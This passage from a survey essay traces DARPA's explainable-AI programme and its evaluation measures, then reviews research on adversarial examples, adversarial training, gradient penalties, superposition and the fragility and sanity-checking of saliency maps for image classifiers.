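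In another project the "user" of the explanation was the classifier itself. Guided Zoom, from the Berkeley-led team, finds the parts of a photograph that led to a prediction and compares them with the parts that supported the same class in training. If they don't match, the program can change its answer. Turek reported these accuracies:

| | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.3% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
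| With Guided Zoom | 85.0% | 88.3% | 88.9% |

This removes about 15% of the errors on the bird data, but it does little for the programme's original aim because it works without anyone having to understand anything.

DARPA also counted *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, the paper behind the BDD-X data set, among the programme's results. The same group later built a driving system that accepts advice in words, and Turek reported that this raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Under the programme's own standard, higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

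### Do the measures predict anything?

Satisfaction and prediction tests are the quickest of the four main measures, since a researcher can run both online in an afternoon. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether they can stand in for measuring task performance. Participants received AI advice with either inductive explanations, which give examples, or deductive ones, which state a rule. They noticed the AI's errors better with examples but preferred and trusted the rules more. Results on the artificial task of predicting the AI's answer also didn't carry over to real decisions.

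This weakens the first of Turek's conclusions, because users may prefer explanations that don't help them. It also suggests that a team reporting only satisfaction or prediction scores had shown very little, though it doesn't discredit DARPA's framework, which included task performance from the start.

Prediction scores have a further problem in games and robotics, where an AI may have dozens of moves to choose from. Suppose an agent values three moves at 10, 9.8 and 2, and plays the first. Ordinary scoring marks a guess of the second or third move as equally wrong, though a person who guessed the second understood the agent almost perfectly. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, several of them from Oregon State, used a measure called Loss in Value, which scores a wrong guess by how much less the agent valued that move than the one it played. The loss is 0.2 for the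 second move and 8 for the third. They used the measure to identify which users the explanations served well. DARPA had brought these researchers into the work, and they were still improving its measures after the programme ended.

### Grad-CAM, network dissection and the order of events

Gunning's 2017 list includes two well-known methods, Grad-CAM and network dissection, as work of the Raytheon BBN team. Grad-CAM's inventors included two of the team's members at Georgia Tech, and network dissection came from MIT. Network dissection labels a network's neurons automatically, using a large set of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts, textures and colours. It finds the areas of each picture where a neuron is most active and measures how much those areas overlap with each outlined concept. A neuron that is active mostly on lamps gets the label "lamp".

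DARPA could hardly have caused the invention of Grad-CAM or network dissection. Selvaraju and colleagues released Grad-CAM in October 2016, before the deadline for proposals, and the first paper on network dissection came out in April 2017, a month before the research began. Members of the Berkeley team had also already published the system that gives written reasons for identifying a bird, and Canny's paper with Kim on attention maps for driving appeared in March 2017. As sponsors usually do, DARPA picked people who had already shown that they could do the work. Its money paid for extensions, software and user studies, and probably for many doctoral students.

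Dates also help to separate the programme from the GDPR, the other event that surveys like to credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | LIME appears |
| April 2016 | EU adopts the GDPR |
| August 2016 | DARPA's call; Goodman and Flaxman post their revised claim that the GDPR "will" create a right to explanation |
| May 2017 | DARPA's research begins; SHAP appears |
| May 2018 | DARPA's teams demonstrate their first systems (7–9 May); the GDPR takes effect (25 May) |
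| 2021 | DARPA's programme ends |

DARPA began planning before the EU adopted the GDPR, and neither of Gunning's presentations mentions the regulation, so it is unlikely to have inspired the programme. The programme can't have started the growth of 2016 either. Its funding could have affected papers from late 2017 onwards, although the call for proposals may have had an effect sooner, because losing bidders had also spent the autumn of 2016 developing ideas. The sharp rise in 2018 is consistent with both DARPA's funding and the adoption of the GDPR, and the yearly counts aren't enough to separate their effects.

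The subjects of the papers are more helpful for separating DARPA's influence from the GDPR's. The GDPR gives researchers a reason to explain decisions about people, such as loan refusals, but not the movements of a simulated drone. Carnegie Mellon's team set out to create "a new scientific discipline for Explainable Reinforcement Learning", and three of DARPA's eleven teams worked on autonomy alone. DARPA's influence is probably clearest in research on explaining agents that act, whereas counterfactual explanations owe much more to the law. The explanations were also meant for different people. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a synopsis on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, still gave the programme's purpose as helping "future warfighters" to understand and manage machine partners, with no mention of anyone's rights.

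### The name, the toolkits and the habit of testing

The term "explainable AI" spread further than the rest of the programme's work. Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA preferred "explainable" to words like "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explaining. The choice shifted the field's focus, at least in principle, towards the person receiving the explanation. It also made the field look younger than it was. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, describes XAI as a branch of AI that DARPA "initially formalised" in 2017, more than forty years after Clancey's colleagues programmed MYCIN to answer the query WHY. DARPA paid a team of psychologists to work on what makes a good explanation, but according to the same review, researchers still have no common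 definition of one and most rely on their own intuition.

The protocol had a more mixed effect. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Seidel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and grouped their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of human and AI. These categories are close to DARPA's list, and the psychology team's questionnaire for rating satisfaction with an explanation is also used well outside the programme. DARPA made user studies a condition of funding for its own teams, but they did not become more common in the field as a whole.

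DARPA's last request was for software, and the teams' contributions went into the Explainable AI Toolkit, a public collection of code, data and papers that opened as the programme closed in 2021. By then LIME and SHAP had been free to download for years and worked with almost any model, so a company that wanted reason codes for its loan refusals had little incentive to look in the toolkit.

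## Adversarial examples and the reading of gradients

DARPA's framework judged an explanation by what it did for the user. Research on adversarial examples led to a more basic check, whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Work on adversarial examples was close to interpretability from the start. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely visible change to a picture can make a deep network misclassify it, but the first half of the paper is about what single units mean. Fergus and Erhan, two of the colleagues, had already tried to picture what networks learn. Fergus had just published the visualisation method with Zeiler, and Erhan had worked on an early one from 2009.

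### What single units mean, and a row of ostriches

To find out what a unit had learned, researchers usually collected the images that activated it most strongly and looked for a shared feature. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random weighted sums of a layer's activations. The top images for a weighted sum had as much in common as those for a single unit. In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one weighted sum shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning probably lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its separate units.

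The 2013 conclusion that random mixtures of units are as interpretable as single units rested on grids of images that the researchers judged by eye. *Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the comparison with its own measure and found that random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than single units did. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units that respond to trees in a network trained without tree labels. The 2013 conclusion was therefore too strong for image networks, though it resembles the later idea of superposition, in which concepts correspond to combinations of neurons.

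In the other half of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They found one for every image they tried, in every network. In one set of examples, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". Random changes were far less effective. With so much noise added that people could hardly read the digits, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

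The altered images also fooled other networks. One set of altered digits that a network always got wrong was misclassified 20.3% of the time by a smaller network of the same type, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors. Some of the examples also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so they could not be a quirk of one training run.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that does not need a deep network. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average size of a weight is m. Someone moves every input by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total change is

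ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0, although no input moves by more than 0.01. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. The shift grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many.

A network has no single list of weights, but its gradient plays the same role close to a given input. The fast gradient sign method therefore computes

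x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J)

where J is the cost that training tries to reduce, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input, and sign keeps only the plus or minus for each pixel. It takes one backward pass through the network. For a weighted sum the method is exact, and a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s went from 1.6% errors to 99% when ε was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the digits. A neural network got 89.4% of its altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

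Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, contrary to the usual guess. This also helps explain why attacks transfer between models. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change to the input that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's.

A saliency map and this attack both use a gradient that measures how the output responds to each pixel. The map uses the gradient of a class score, and the attack uses the gradient of the cost. Simonyan and colleagues posted their maps in December 2013, the same month as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. If the gradient at three pixels is 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1, the map displays only the sizes, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, while the attack uses only the signs and moves the pixels by +ε, −ε and +ε. The search for counterfactual explanations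 also uses gradients, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) examines why it produces adversarial examples in deep networks.

Saliency maps of ordinary networks mostly look like speckle. The speckle may be accurate, though many researchers treated it as a defect of the maps. An adversarial attack can work by adding up small effects from many pixels, and if a network really is slightly sensitive to thousands of scattered pixels, an accurate map of that sensitivity will be speckled.

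Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered examples as well as clean ones. They minimised

½ J(x) + ½ J(x′)

and generated new altered images throughout, so that the images always targeted the current version of the network. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. They mentioned in passing that the trained network's weights had become "significantly more localized and interpretable". They supported this only with a picture of the weights, but it is an early report of a link between robustness and readability.

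### Penalising the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, were among the first to study the two problems together. Doshi-Velez had called for more rigorous tests of interpretability earlier that year. They worried that techniques for smoothing a saliency map might hide a network's real sensitivity to the background, and suggested that it may be "fundamentally hard for adversarially vulnerable models to be fully interpretable". So they changed the network instead of the map, by training it to minimise

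H + λ‖∇H‖²

H is the usual cost, and the second term penalises large gradients of that cost with respect to the input. The idea came from a 1992 paper by Drucker and LeCun. LeCun later argued against the need for interpretability in the NIPS debate.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. Their networks resisted attacks designed for other networks, and at larger values of ε they usually did better than networks with adversarial training. But the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them, a serious weakness because an attacker may have a copy of the model. Adding adversarial training helped on the house numbers.

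They also showed 11 people images of digits that the attack had altered until the network misread each one as a chosen target digit. They asked which digit a reasonable classifier would see.

| | Digits: people chose the target | Digits: mistake judged reasonable | House numbers: people chose the target | House numbers: mistake judged reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
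| Network with gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The changes that fooled the penalised network were more often ones that people could recognise, such as turning a 0 into something like a 6. This suggests that its gradients pointed to strokes rather than speckle. But with so few participants, the differences in reasonable mistakes fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study also tested altered images, not saliency maps. For the maps, Ross and Doshi-Velez offered side-by-side pictures and said they could not make any quantitative claims.

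Their introduction cites the pneumonia model and the investigation of COMPAS as reasons to want explanations. As with LIME, the experiments used neither medical nor court data, and adversarial attacks influenced the design of the penalty more than medical or court uses did.

### Clearer maps from robust networks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found a similar effect with a stronger form of adversarial training. This method searches in several steps for the most damaging change to each training image within a fixed limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The gradients looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed the edges of objects in the robust ones, without any smoothing. When the researchers allowed much larger changes, the altered images often looked to people like real members of another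 class.

They suggest this is because people ignore tiny changes to a picture, so a network that has learned to ignore them too must rely on features closer to those people use. They called these experiments "only exploratory" and did not test the maps on people.

The same paper illustrates what the network gives up with an artificial task in which one input agrees with the right answer 95% of the time. Many other inputs are each almost useless, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier relies on that average, which an attacker can reverse by shifting each weak input very slightly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data can get no more than 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input gets 95% right with or without the attack.

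The gradient of the first classifier spreads over all the weak inputs and would look like speckle on a map, while the gradient of the second has one bright spot. Both maps would be accurate. The second is easier to read because training produced a simpler and slightly less accurate model, not because the explanation method is better.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the judgement by eye with a number. They defined the alignment of an image x with its gradient g as

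α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖

which is large when the gradient resembles the image. For a weighted sum with no constant term, this is exactly the distance from x to the nearest input that the model would classify differently. For example, if x = (3, 4) and the weights are also (3, 4), the distance is 25 / 5 = 5. If the weights are (4, −3), it is 0 and any tiny change can flip the answer. So for linear models, a gradient that looks like the input and resistance to attack are the same thing.

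Etmann and colleagues then trained networks with the same kind of penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez had used, at many different strengths. On ImageNet photographs, typical alignment rose steadily with typical robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off. But within a given network, alignment and robustness showed no visible correlation across individual ImageNet photographs. A clear map for one photograph is therefore no evidence that the network resists attacks on that photograph. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between photographs and digits to the networks departing further from a linear model on photographs.

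Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is, as they acknowledge. The black areas of a digit image have a value of zero, so they add nothing to the numerator, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. A map that reproduced the photograph would get the highest possible alignment but would show a reader little about which part of the photograph mattered.

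A later test suggests that robustness makes gradients more readable only up to a point. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares gradients with the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. The resemblance increased with robustness at first and then declined, and on a larger data set the excessively robust networks also lost accuracy. A possible explanation is that networks benefit from ignoring changes that make an image unrealistic, but miss differences that matter if they also ignore realistic changes.

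### Patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras, Santurkar and others in the same MIT group next looked for weak but useful inputs in real photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed. Useful features that fail the second condition are non-robust. Their main experiment had four steps:

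1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set is wrong. The networks nevertheless learned to classify normal photographs:

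| Training data | CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same wrong class for every member of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, where every dog carries, for example, the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible dog would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, which must contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

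In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attacks. Vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, since ordinary training does not favor a visible ear over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

If an ordinary image network relies on patterns that people can't see, any explanation that makes sense to people must leave out part of what the network used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful and faithful while models rely on such features, and that the models have to be trained differently. They particularly criticize methods that force explanations to look natural, because these hide features the model depends on. The problem is smaller for a lender's model,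 because its inputs are named columns such as income.

Other researchers have disputed how much the experiment explains. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other causes too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the invisible patterns are real features when different ways of training a network are considered. People may also perceive some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that human subjects agreed with the machine's labels well above chance for two methods of generating adversarial images.

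The problem for explanations remains despite these objections, because it only requires ordinary networks to use some predictive patterns that people would not recognise. The 63.3% result is strong evidence that they do.

### Superposition as a cause

In 2025 and 2026, researchers in mechanistic interpretability proposed a cause inside the network. Under superposition, the directions that represent different concepts overlap, so the network's reading of concept j is

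aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is how active the concept really is, and the sum adds interference from every other concept i in proportion to the overlap vⱼ·vᵢ of their directions. Suppose "ostrich" overlaps by 0.1 with 50 unrelated concepts. If an ordinary photograph fully activates two of them, they add 0.2 to the reading for "ostrich", and the network can learn to ignore anything below, say, 0.5. An attacker who activates all 50 by only 0.3 adds 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5. It is the same arithmetic as in the fast gradient sign method, but with concepts in place of pixels.

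Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks represented, and the more vulnerable they generally became to adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much as in the adversarially trained one.

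In a real image network, ResNet18, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to control superposition directly in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions that differed in robustness and found that the autoencoders reproduced the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation, but the measure is indirect, and robust networks might produce activations that are easier to compress. They also found that strongly attacked images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last group of layers as clean images did.

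Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made more exact predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In an artificial task, the attacks they calculated from the overlaps between concepts aligned almost perfectly with those a standard algorithm found. Attacks transferred between two networks 98% of the time when the data forced both to arrange their concepts in the same way, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

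Stevinson and colleagues got more mixed results on photographs. They forced image classifiers to pass everything through a narrow layer before choosing among ten classes, then measured how well the overlaps predicted each attack's side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so something else must explain much of those networks' vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that their attack formula does not by itself establish superposition as the source.

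The explanation also depends on the evidence that superposition is common. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire with Gorton and Lewis, disputes that evidence. If Cammarata is right, overlap between neurons is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples, though concepts could still interfere in the narrower layers that carry information through a network.

### Same label, different map

In 2017, researchers also began to apply adversarial changes to explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that a change too small to see can transform the saliency map without changing the network's answer. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), they demonstrated this with plain gradients and with two more elaborate methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In each case the map moved to parts of the picture that a person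 would not consider important.

In a deep network, the boundary between two classes is curved and the gradient points roughly across it, so a small step along a bend can turn the gradient sharply without changing the predicted class. This couldn't happen in a linear model, where the gradient is the same for every input. The fragility of gradient maps comes from nonlinearity, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the fragility of predictions to networks being too linear.

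The map may correctly describe the network at the altered image, so it is not clearly at fault. But people read a map as the reason for a decision, and they expect two images that look identical and get the same answer to have the same reason. Ghorbani and colleagues advised caution with explanations, especially in medicine and economics, though they did not think explanations are meaningless. Their warning applies to saliency maps for X-rays, where a doctor can't see whether a slightly different image would have given another map. People can also manipulate explanations on purpose to make a model appear to rely on something harmless.

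### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods for a fault that can occur without an attacker. They reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a method that helps people debug the network must give a different map when the weights change. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels, from which it could not learn which features identify a bird, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

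Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps were largely independent of both the weights and the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided backpropagation passes back only positive signals at each layer, which produces crisp outlines of the objects in a picture. An edge detector would produce similar outlines without any information about the classes.

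The failure of those maps is the clearest evidence that a convincing example is a poor test of a method. They were among the most attractive, and a sharp outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", so a researcher judging by eye would have preferred them to speckled maps that were faithful to the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of this test depends on the task. Most photographs show one object, so the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper's experiments used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So a method can fail the test on ordinary photographs and still carry some information about the network.

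Passing the random-weights test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change when the weights change and still give a misleading account of the trained network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, including plain gradients and DeepLIFT, whose maps Ghorbani and colleagues had distorted. Still, the test is easy to run and needs no human subjects, and it is now a routine check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports it for its own maps.

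### Steadier explanations

The simplest response to fragile saliency maps is to average them. SmoothGrad, which Google researchers released a few months before Ghorbani and colleagues' paper, adds random noise to an image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the mean. It was meant to remove speckle, but averaging also makes a map harder to change. In 2019, Levine, Singla and Feizi showed that a modified version comes with a guarantee. If an attacker's change to the image stays within a certain size, at least a calculated share of the most important pixels will remain among the most important.

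The guarantee works because the noise obscures the difference between the original and the altered image. Suppose the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of σ and the whole change to the image has a length of σ/2. The distributions of noisy copies of the two images then overlap by about 80%. If each pixel's importance lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noisy copies can differ by at most 0.2 between the two images. Doubling the noise roughly halves this limit, but it also obscures more of the image that the network has to classify.

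Another option is to average over networks. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, used Bayesian neural networks, which hold a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one. They found that ordinary networks' saliency maps were brittle even when an attack failed to change the prediction. The Bayesian networks' maps were considerably more stable, including under direct attacks on the explanations.

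Ross and Doshi-Velez's objection to smoothing applies here too. A smoothed map describes the network's average behaviour around an image rather than its behaviour on that image, so it may hide a real sensitivity to the background. Carbone and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their predictions can come from the same range of networks as their maps. Training a network to have smaller or steadier gradients avoids more of it, because the map's stability then comes from the network itself.

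### What explanation has done for defence

Explanation research has helped only a little in defending models. The most successful defence is still adversarial training, which comes from optimisation. It requires an attack and a way to update the weights, but no understanding of what the network has learned. Readable gradients were a by-product of this training, which is why Tsipras and colleagues called them an "unexpected" benefit.

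The gradient penalty is the best example of a defence that came partly from thinking about explanations, but it was weak against attackers who had the model. Etmann and colleagues suggested training networks directly to align the gradient with the image, but noted that the formula also penalises large gradients, which might account for any gain. Ilyas and colleagues could filter fragile features out of a data set, but they needed a robust network to identify which features to keep.

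Examining gradients has been more useful for exposing bad defences. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that defensive distillation appeared to resist the fast gradient sign method because the gradients had shrunk to almost nothing, so the attack changed the image little or not at all. The protection disappeared when they used altered images from another network. Tsipras and colleagues used the same reasoning to support a defence. They found that following a robust network's gradient turned a picture into a recognisable member of another class, which made it less likely that the network's robustness was only apparent.

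The work on superposition might eventually lead to better defences, since it predicts which adversarial changes will succeed. Stevinson and colleagues have so far left the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of concepts to future work. If Gorton and Lewis are right that superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, a defence that removed it would require the network to be larger or to represent fewer concepts.
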